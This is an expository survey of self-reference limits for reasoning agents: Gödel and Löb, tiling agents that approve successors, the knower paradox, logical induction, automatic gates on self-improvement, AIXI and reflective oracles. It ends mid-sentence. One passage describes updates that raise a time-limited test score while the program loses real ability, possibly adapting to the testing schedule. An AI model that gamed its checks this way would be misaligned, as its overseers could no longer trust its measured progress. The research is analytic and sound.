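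Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to any consistent formal system *F* whose axioms can be listed by a program and which includes enough arithmetic to reason about programs and proofs. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The first theorem states that there is a sentence of arithmetic that *F* can neither prove nor disprove. The second states that *F* cannot prove its own consistency.

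Gödel's undecided sentence, *G*, is equivalent to "*F* does not prove *G*". Since numbers can encode sentences and proofs, *G* is an ordinary claim about whole numbers, though a very long one. Suppose *F* proved *G*. *F* can check any finite proof, so it would also prove that it proves *G*, which contradicts *G*. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, which means *G* is true. Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that *F* doesn't prove the negation of *G* either, but in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found another sentence for which consistency is enough.

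*F* can carry out the main part of this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". Since *F* does not prove *G*, it does not prove that *F* is consistent.

A larger system can prove *G*. If we add the axiom "*F* is consistent" to *F*, the resulting system proves *G*, though it leaves a new sentence of its own undecided. As with the missing rows of the diagonal argument, every such system omits some truth, but another system can prove it, because any true sentence can serve as an axiom. A system can also come close to proving its own consistency. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, has infinitely many axioms, but any contradiction would use only finitely many of them. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ZFC can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove the single statement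 that all these finite sets are consistent.

Gödel's theorem implies nothing directly about minds. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are not machines, because a person can see that *G* is true while *F* cannot prove it. But Gödel's argument shows only that *G* is true *if F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, a person would have to know that *F* is consistent, which is hard to know about a system complicated enough to describe their own reasoning. The theorem implies nothing about data either. *G* is a claim about numbers, and its truth gives no reason to think that a traffic record contains a pattern nobody can learn.

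### Löb's theorem

Consistency is a weak kind of reliability. Suppose we add to *F* the false axiom "*F* is inconsistent". The resulting system is still consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but it proves a falsehood. A reasoner might therefore want to prove the stronger claim that whatever it proves is true.

Write □φ for "*F* proves φ". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that if *F* proves □φ → φ, then *F* already proves φ. His proof relies on three facts about provability:

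- If *F* proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves that sentence.
- *F* proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), so it can reason about combining its own proofs.
- *F* proves □φ → □□φ, which states the fact at the top of this list inside *F*.

Suppose *F* proves □φ → φ. The construction behind *G* also yields a sentence ψ that *F* proves equivalent to "if *F* proves ψ, then φ".

1. One half of this equivalence is ψ → (□ψ → φ), so *F* proves that.
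2. *F* therefore proves that it proves it. Reasoning about how its proofs combine, *F* obtains □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Since *F* also proves □ψ → □□ψ, it obtains □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption *F* proves □φ → φ, so it obtains □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *F* proves ψ.
6. *F* therefore proves □ψ as well, and with the result of step 4 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that *F* never proves 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem. The theorem also applies to other sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A proof in *F* that "if *F* proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" would yield a proof of the conjecture itself. A consistent system therefore proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. It cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, because it would then prove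 every sentence, including 0 = 1.

### Handing over to a successor

Suppose a program, Alpha, controls a drawbridge and opens it only after proving in *F* that opening is safe. Its engineers offer to replace it with Beta, a faster program that follows the same rule with the same *F*, and Alpha has to prove that the replacement is safe. Alpha can prove that if Beta takes an action *b*, then *F* proves "*b* is safe". To conclude that *b* is safe, Alpha must also prove "if *F* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe.

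*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, like repeated tiles in a pattern. An agent, Alpha, could check each possible action of its successor, Beta, in advance, but then it would have to do Beta's work, so a faster successor would be of little use. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same difficulty, because the rewritten program is its successor.

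A stronger system helps, but only for a limited number of handovers. Let *F*₀ be *F*, and let each *F*ₙ₊₁ add to *F*ₙ the axioms that whatever *F*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *F*₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses *F*₉, which can approve one that uses *F*₈. Each successor has a weaker logic than its predecessor, even if its hardware is better. After ten handovers, the agent uses *F*₀ and can approve no further successor in this way.

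*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways around this decline. Both give an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper's own remedy is to let the successor reason but not act, so Beta could look for proofs while Alpha would keep control of the bridge. This makes the problem tractable, but it means that a self-modifying agent may rewrite only some parts of its code and that Alpha must stay in place permanently.

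Too much trust is also a problem. In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent has to ensure that a button gets pressed some day, but may put off pressing it if it can prove that a successor will ensure that it gets pressed. If every agent in an endless line can prove this and puts it off, the button never gets pressed.

### The knower paradox

A reasoner could have other grounds for knowledge than proofs in *F*, so perhaps it can know that it is reliable without proving it. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that this leads to a contradiction under assumptions that look harmless. As Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states the theorem, one cannot consistently add all of these to arithmetic:

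- Whatever the agent knows is true.
- For each sentence, the agent knows that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true.
- The agent knows whatever follows by arithmetic from something it knows.

Let κ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent knows that κ is false".

1. Suppose κ is true. Then the agent knows that κ is false, and whatever it knows is true, so κ is false. The supposition contradicts itself, so κ is false.
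2. This argument uses only arithmetic and the claim that if the agent knows that κ is false, then κ is false. The agent knows that claim, so it also knows the conclusion that κ is false.
3. But then κ is true, which contradicts the first step.

*The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* compares this with Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language such as that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

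Ann's state-space model, with its four combinations of rain and football, satisfies all three assumptions without contradiction because no event E in it is the same as the event that Ann knows E doesn't happen. Sentences like κ introduce this kind of self-reference, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in a language that contains them. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two other logics that avoid the contradiction.

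*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) notes that one way to avoid the contradiction is to keep the agent truthful but weaken its knowledge that it is. Weakening the truthfulness and keeping the agent's belief in it does not work. Suppose an agent may have false beliefs but believes that whatever it believes is true. It can still follow the argument and conclude that κ is false. If it also notices that it believes this, it will conclude that κ is true as well. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) says that merely believing in one's own soundness is already enough to make a reasoner inconsistent.

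*The Rule of Global Necessitation* uses Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge to explain how someone could know things without knowing that what they know is true. This may seem odd, since truth is part of what "know" means. Mathematicians might come to know that mathematics is sound through an argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one.

Gorbow keeps the agent's knowledge of its truthfulness and restricts the notion of truth instead. His theory includes the axiom that if an agent knows a sentence, that sentence is true. One may infer a sentence from a proof that it is true, but one may not always make this inference while reasoning from a supposition, as the first step of the paradox requires. The solution has a drawback that Vann McGee had already identified in his work on truth. Any finite part of the theory holds for the ordinary whole numbers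 under some reading of "knows" and "true", but no single reading makes the whole theory hold for them.

### Knowing the code or knowing that it is truthful

A machine's self-model could be a copy of its program, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes available. A *knowing machine* is one for which a program can list everything it knows, and it is *truthful* if everything it knows is true. Write *K* for "the machine knows that", and *W*ₑ for the set of numbers that program *e* lists. For a formula φ(*x*) about a number *x*, compare

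$$K\,\exists e\,\forall x\,(K\varphi(x)\leftrightarrow x\in W_e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists e\,K\,\forall x\,(K\varphi(x)\leftrightarrow x\in W_e).$$

The left formula means that the machine knows that *some* program lists the numbers for which it knows φ(*x*). The right formula means that it knows this about one particular program. Similarly, a family doctor may know that there are treatments he is unaware of without knowing which ones they are.

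William Reinhardt proved that a machine cannot satisfy the formula on the right for every φ if it also knows that it is truthful. He conjectured that it could satisfy the one on the left, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2018) built a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful, a result that goes back to his 2013 dissertation.

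No machine can know both which program it is and that it is truthful. Suppose a machine knows that it is program *e* and that it is truthful, and let *G* now be the sentence "program *e* does not list *G*". The machine can reason, "If I know *G*, then *G* is true, because I am truthful. But if I know *G*, then program *e* lists it, because I am program *e*, and so *G* is false. So I do not know *G*. Program *e* therefore does not list *G*, and *G* is true." The machine has now proved *G*, so it knows *G* and program *e* lists it. But then *G* is false, which contradicts the machine's truthfulness.

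Carlson's machine can conclude "I do not know the sentence that my own program does not list", but it can't apply this to a particular program because it doesn't know which program it is. Alexander's machine knows which program it is, but it can't rule out that it knows *G* and *G* is false.

Alexander's construction starts with a list of axioms for every number *n*. Each list contains arithmetic, the usual rules for knowledge except truthfulness, and the claim that the machine knows exactly what program *n* lists. It also contains the claim that the machine knows all of these axioms. Some program lists everything that follows from the axioms for a given *n*, but for most *n* that program is not program *n*. By Kleene's theorem, there is an *n* for which the two are the same, so the claim about the machine's code is true for that *n*. The other axioms are also true, so everything the machine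 derives from them is true.

Alexander can therefore prove that the machine is truthful, though the machine does not know this itself. Adding the fact as an axiom would not repair the omission, because the enlarged machine would run a different program. It would know that the old machine was truthful, but not that it is truthful itself.

Alexander reports that there are infinite families of machines in which each machine knows the exact code of all the others and knows that those ranked below it are truthful, as long as the ranking does not descend forever. If it does, no such family exists in which the machines also know some basic facts about infinite orderings. The machines in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequences must therefore lack at least one of these kinds of knowledge.

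### Prices in place of proofs

An agent may not need proof that it is reliable if it can assign the claim a suitable probability. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers hypothetical estimators that change their estimates in response to arguments short of proof. The paper suggests that such an estimator could plausibly trust itself without running into Löb's theorem, but says that investigating this properly would require a clearer picture of how the estimators would work.

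Ordinary probability theory does not provide a standard for a reasoner that has yet to work out everything its beliefs imply. It requires a sentence to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a finite calculation from the axioms of arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of the digit without doing the calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) propose a different standard, *logical induction*, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

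"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents on day *n* corresponds to a probability of 0.3 on that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of established sentences. Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

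Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", and about a tenth of the digits are sevens. A trader that sells one share for each digit makes about 20 cents per share on average. Because no trader can do this forever, the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. Similarly, if a fast program produces a sequence of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one near a dollar, long before the theorem prover reaches it. Garrabrant and colleagues report that a program can compute such a market for any theorem prover.

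The market also does better than *F* on questions of consistency. If the theorem prover's axioms are consistent, the market learns to set a price near a dollar on the claim that they produce no contradiction within a specified period, however long. But the price of the full claim that they are consistent never converges to a dollar, because that happens only for sentences that the theorem prover eventually proves.

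The self-knowledge theorem covers claims about the market's own prices, of the form "today's price of φ is between *a* and *b*". φ, *a* and *b* may change from day to day as long as a fast program can generate them. The market prices such a claim near a dollar if φ's price is inside the range by more than a small margin, and near zero if it is outside by more than that margin. Both the margin and the error in the claim's price shrink towards zero over time.

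Let χₙ be the sentence "on day *n*, the price of χₙ is below *p*". Suppose *p* is 80 cents. If the market charges 70, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share for 70 cents gets a dollar. If the market charges 90, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 90 cents. If the price stayed too low or too high, a trader could make money indefinitely, so it has to move towards 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to *p* for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

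No price is exactly right, because the sentence changes from true to false at *p* and so has no fixed point, as in Oakes's example of rain. Traders cannot exploit this because their orders must change continuously with the price, so they cannot buy a whole share just below 80 cents and sell one just above. The margin in the self-knowledge theorem has the same effect. The market can determine that the price is very close to 80 cents, but may not be able to determine on which side. A later market can look up the old price and find out, but by then there is a new sentence about its own price.

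When *p* is 50 cents, this is Putnam's diagonal sequence again. Pricing the sentences near 50 cents keeps the market from losing money on them forever, though it does not predict them.

The market's estimates of its own future prices are closer to the drawbridge problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that today's price of a sentence comes to match today's estimate of its later price. This doesn't rule out a reasoner that assigns a probability of 0.5 and expects its future self to be certain of the wrong answer in every case, because the average would still be 0.5. They therefore also prove a stronger result, which is roughly that today's price, conditional on the later price being above *p*, should be at least about *p*. The condition has to be slightly blurred around *p*. With a sharp cutoff, the result would fail for the sentence "the later price of this sentence will be below *p*", which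 is certainly false if its later price is above *p*.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor may assign unreasonable probabilities for the first billion days, and the theorems give no useful bound on when they will improve. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is computable but inefficient, and it does not choose what to think about. It also does not make decisions, so it would not determine whether Alpha should hand over the bridge.

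### Approving one's own changes

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study that decision for agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and call their results mathematical sketches.

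Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that plans in advance how it will respond to every situation it might meet. If only the agent's outward behaviour affects the outcome, then for every plan in which it rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Both plans have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation and so has no later self to trust.

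An agent that chooses one action at a time may have a good reason to change itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns an 80 percent chance to its other choice being red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red, although always pressing green would pay more. To prove that such an agent would not choose to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never falls into traps like this, an assumption they describe as bold and unjustifiable.

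Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether any automatic gate, such as a test suite or an automated reviewer, can reliably decide which changes to a program to accept. Suppose a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A new program is an improvement on the current one if it scores higher. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can approve every improvement and nothing else.

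The proof is correct. Take a program *p* that outputs 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program *q* that runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*, outputs 0 if the gate approves, and outputs 1 if it refuses. So *q* is an improvement if the gate refuses it, but not if the gate approves it. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

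Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. It also has little to do with approving changes to *oneself*, because it applies equally to a gate that someone else operates. The self-reference is in the candidate, which contains the gate's code, like the box that flashes the opposite of whatever colour it receives. A second gate could run the first and classify this candidate correctly, but it would misclassify some other candidate.

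The result has two proven extensions. Making random choices does not help a gate that must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. It also doesn't help to require only that the gate pick one improvement from any list of proposals that contains one, even if the gate can read the code of the program that generates the list. Hiding the gate's code may stop a designer from finding the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

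A gate that refuses every change meets half of the requirement, because it never approves a bad one. A more useful gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. They call the gate sound by construction, but that depends on its proof system being sound. By Löb's theorem, a gate that reasons in that same system cannot prove this in general. Alpha's problem returns if a proposed change would replace the proof checker itself.

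Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore both halves of the requirement for a modified score. If a program gets credit only for answers it gives within *T* steps, a gate can run each candidate for *T* steps and compare the results. The troublesome candidate now fails because it has to run the gate, which takes more than *T* steps.

But the gate then doesn't measure what happens after *T* steps. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that exploits this without any self-reference. Suppose the original program solves all of 100 tasks, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the program fast enough to get credit for one task and causes it to fail another. After 50 updates, the score under the time limit has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 100 to 50. Every update met the gate's criterion. An occasional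 test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such losses can grow if the proposed updates adapt to the schedule of those tests.

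## A learning agent inside the world it models

Unlike a gate, which only has to accept or refuse a program it is given, a learning agent has to find out what its world is like while acting in it, and its actions are part of that world. The standard idealized version of such an agent is not itself among the hypotheses it considers.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced this ideal, which he called AIXI, in 2000. At every step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It extends Solomonoff's mixture from prediction to action by considering every program that could be turning its actions into observations and rewards. A program *q* of ℓ(*q*) bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, and AIXI drops it once it disagrees with what has happened. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice at step *k* as

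$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

*U* is the computer that runs the programs. The sum on the right is the total weight of all programs that would output these observations *o* and rewards *r* when given the actions *a*. The rest of the formula averages over what AIXI might observe at each future step up to a final step *m*, assuming that it picks the best action each time.

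Suppose only one step remains and two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80 percent. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 only for going left, and the longer one gives a reward of 3 only for going right, the expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left.

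Under some assumptions, AIXI does well in every computable world. But AIXI itself is not computable, so no program in its class behaves exactly as it does. This doesn't matter while AIXI is alone, because it chooses its actions and doesn't need to predict them. When the world contains a second AIXI, however, that world lies outside even Levin's wider class, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth then no longer applies. Having the agent also predict its own actions does not solve this. Cole Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that such an agent's behaviour still falls outside its class and that it fails to learn from certain adversarial sequences.

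### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind can hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI is like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same parts as everything around her, and the world may contain copies of her.

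Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she can't store even one exact, detailed hypothesis about it. She could hold her own source code, as a self-printing program does, but not a full account of everything else. Her hypothesis class therefore doesn't include the true world, and she has to revise her beliefs in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't cover.

An agent's knowledge of itself can even make it harder for the agent to choose. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

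1. Suppose *P* has a proof. An agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.
3. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent's formal system can establish this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves *P*.
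4. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

An agent that reasons with probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain it won't take the $10, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what it would gain by taking the money. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's self-model to give every action a nonzero probability.

### Two players of matching pennies

A game between two learners is the simplest setting in which a learner must model something that is also modeling it. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Bob each show a coin. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer argued that, to learn each other's strategies, each player needs a *grain of truth*, meaning that each gives some weight, however small, to the other's actual strategy. In a repeated game, such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium,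 in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

The condition is easy to violate. Suppose Ann and Bob each treat the other as a coin of unknown bias, predict by Laplace's rule (counting a probability of exactly one half as a prediction of heads), and play the best reply. Bob then plays 3 tails, then 7 heads, then 11 tails, while Ann plays 1 head, then 5 tails, then 9 heads, and their runs keep getting longer. Neither notices the pattern, because each one's hypothesis class contains only coins and leaves out the real opponent, who is a learner.

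Ann could add the hypothesis that Bob uses Laplace's rule. She would then predict his moves and win every round, so Bob would need a hypothesis about her new strategy. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop in general terms. When one player adds the other's strategy to her class of hypotheses, her beliefs change, and so does her best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from the other player's class. Stopping the loop requires a class that already contains the best strategies for players whose hypotheses come from that class.

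Small classes of this kind exist. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some round *t*, then defects, and responds to any earlier defection by defecting forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, some best reply is also in the class.

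Matching pennies is harder because two players can't both predict each other perfectly. If they could, Ann would make the coins match and Bob would make them differ. At least one player has to be unpredictable, but a player who maximises expected winnings has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same expected value.

### An oracle for questions about its own users

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle for the halting problem can tell which ordinary programs stop, but not which programs with access to that oracle stop. Answering that question takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle.

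The machines can toss coins, so their outputs have probabilities. Each question to the oracle is whether a given machine, on a given input, outputs heads with a probability above a given threshold *p*. If the machine always stops with an answer, the oracle must say yes when the probability is above *p* and no when it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

A machine can be designed to contradict the oracle. It obtains its own code by Kleene's theorem, asks the oracle whether the machine will output heads with a probability above one half, and does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine never outputs heads, and if the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs heads, so both answers are wrong. The table adds the cases in between.

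| Chance that the oracle says yes | Chance of heads | Answer the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any answer |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always no |
| 1 | 0 | always no |

Only the middle row is consistent. The oracle returns yes half the time, so the machine outputs heads half the time, and the rule allows a random answer when the probability of heads is exactly one half.

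The machine still can't use the oracle to recreate the paradox. To do that, it would need to know that a probability equals the threshold exactly. Any machine can narrow down a probability as far as it likes by asking about one half, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on, but it can never confirm that the two are equal.

### Why such an oracle exists

The table resolves the case of a single machine. A reflective oracle has to be consistent for all machines at once, including machines that query it about each other in a loop. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem.

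The contrary machine's rule can be drawn as a graph, with the oracle's chance of saying yes on the horizontal axis and the answers the rule permits on the vertical axis. Below one half, the oracle must always say yes, so the graph is flat at 1. Above one half, it must always say no, so the graph is flat at 0. An ordinary function with this jump has no fixed point, just as no forecast is right for drivers who always do the opposite. But at exactly one half the rule permits every answer, so a vertical line joins the two levels, and the diagonal crosses that line at one half, giving a fixed point.

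Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that this works for rules that assign a whole set of permitted points to each point, provided that the sets are convex and not empty and that the graph includes its own edges. The oracle needs a version for infinitely many dimensions, which Ky Fan published in 1952. As Wyeth and colleagues set out the proof, a single point now lists the oracle's chance of saying yes to every question and the output probabilities of every machine in every state. From any such list, one can work out which lists may follow it:

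- A machine about to toss a coin gets the average of its two possible next states.
- A machine about to consult the oracle gets an average weighted by the chances of each answer.
- Each question gets the answers that its threshold permits.

The theorem guarantees that some list is among its own permitted successors, and this list describes a reflective oracle. A machine that runs forever without an output puts no limit on its entry in the list, so the oracle can treat it as having any output probabilities. The oracle's answers therefore do not reveal which machines stop.

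There are many such lists, and the theorem gives no method for finding one. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities.

### Learners that belong to their own class

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a coin-tossing machine can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. They prove that it also contains a mixture that gives weight to every member, and a best reply to that mixture. A Bayesian learner that uses the mixture as its prior and plays this best reply is therefore a member of the class it is learning about.

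The best reply shows what the oracle contributes. An ordinary program can estimate the value of each action ever more closely, but if two values are equal, it may never find out. With the oracle, a player scales the values to lie between 0 and 1 and builds a machine that outputs heads with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\big(V_{\text{heads}}-V_{\text{tails}}+1\big).$$

If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.4, this probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns "above one half" and the player shows heads. If the two are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half, the oracle answers at random, and the player loses nothing by following the answer.

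Two theorems describe what such players learn. The first covers a known game that they repeat for ever while seeing each other's moves. If all the players are Bayesians who start from the mixture, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing heads about half the time without being told to randomise.

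In the other theorem, the players don't know the game and may not know that there are other players. They use *Thompson sampling*, which means they draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act as if it were true for a while, and then draw again. For any margin, however small, the chance that each player's strategy is within that margin of a best reply approaches 1. The theorem holds for every computable game, and the strategies are limit-computable.

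John Nachbar proved in 1997 that no class can meet several conditions of this kind at once. One of them is roughly that every random strategy has a deterministic stand-in within the class. His result does not rule out the class used by Wyeth and colleagues, because their class breaks that condition. One of its strategies queries the oracle in round *t* about what the *t*-th machine is more likely to do, and does the opposite. It therefore differs from every deterministic strategy in some round, just as the altered diagonal differs from every row. This strategy is still in the class, because the oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction when the strategy queries it about itself.

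Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, heads and tails will almost never be worth exactly the same, so rational players will almost never randomise. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. They add that the oracle can make the two values equal by how it fills in the missing probabilities of machines that never stop. This preserves the theorem, but it makes random play depend on an exact equality that a real machine with rounding errors could hardly maintain.

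The same construction helps an agent that predicts itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI* in 2023. AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI learns what it tends to do from its own past actions. It then chooses the next action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. Since the self-model learns from a record of such choices, it comes to expect more of them, and under certain assumptions Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's own strategy is among those it considers possible for itself, and Catt and colleagues gave no class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is true for the class of strategies that use a reflective oracle, even if the agent's environment uses the same oracle. Another technical assumption concerns how the agent would behave after actions it does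 not normally take, and nobody has shown that it holds for any class.

### Predicting oneself as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, while Meulemans and colleagues' agent combines them. Its hypotheses are *universes*, each of which describes both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings, including any other agents. After acting, the agent updates its beliefs about the universe on both its action and what it then observes.

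This matters when other agents resemble the learning agent. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If the agent thinks its opponent will cooperate with probability *c* whatever the agent does, its expected score is 3*c* for cooperating and 1 + 4*c* for defecting, so it always defects. But suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its opponent is an exact copy, which will make the same choice, and a 20 percent chance that its opponent will toss a fair coin. Its expected score is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperates.

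The calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence about what its copy will do, although the choice doesn't affect the copy. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, and many of them reject it in favour of causal decision theory, under which the agent should defect even against its copy. Meulemans and colleagues say they use the evidential theory because it opens new routes to cooperation and suits current prediction models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another. These are good reasons to study such agents, but they don't settle which theory is right.

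Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's mixture gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions of its own actions and of everything else almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because the true universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe may therefore change which universe is true. The researchers satisfy the assumption in two ways, by extending reflective oracles to universes and by proving that there is a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

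The preference for short programs also makes these agents expect to meet others like themselves. If an agent's program takes 10,000 bits, describing two copies of it takes little more than 10,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 20,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its surroundings.

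Parts of the scheme resemble existing programs. The game-playing program MuZero plans a few moves ahead and trains a network to predict the resulting choices. An agent that plans *k* steps ahead and then relies on its self-model can improve in the same way. Once the self-model has learned to predict *k*-step planning, planning another *k* steps on top of it amounts to planning 2*k* steps, and so on. Under further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues show that this converges to planning without limit. Large models that predict actions and observations together also approximate the scheme. But the theorems do not guarantee that a trained network gives any weight to the universe it is in.

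### Learning a rule without modelling the rest

All these results require some hypothesis that is true of the whole world. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle can work under a weaker assumption. Suppose every second digit of a sequence repeats the digit before it, and something chooses the other digits based on the predictor's forecasts. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn even the repetition rule, although a version whose probabilities add up to 1 does learn it.

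Kusum considers a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts but moves any that break the rule to the nearest permitted value. An ordinary hypothesis class might leave this hypothesis out because it depends on the predictor, but a class with a reflective oracle contains it. A mixture can do worse than any given hypothesis in its class by at most a fixed number of bits, so the predictor can't keep breaking the rule forever, even if it has no model of the digits that the rule doesn't cover.

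The theorem also applies to rules that give only a range, such as a chance of a jam between 10 and 90 percent. If *d*ₜ is the distance of forecast *t* from the permitted range, then

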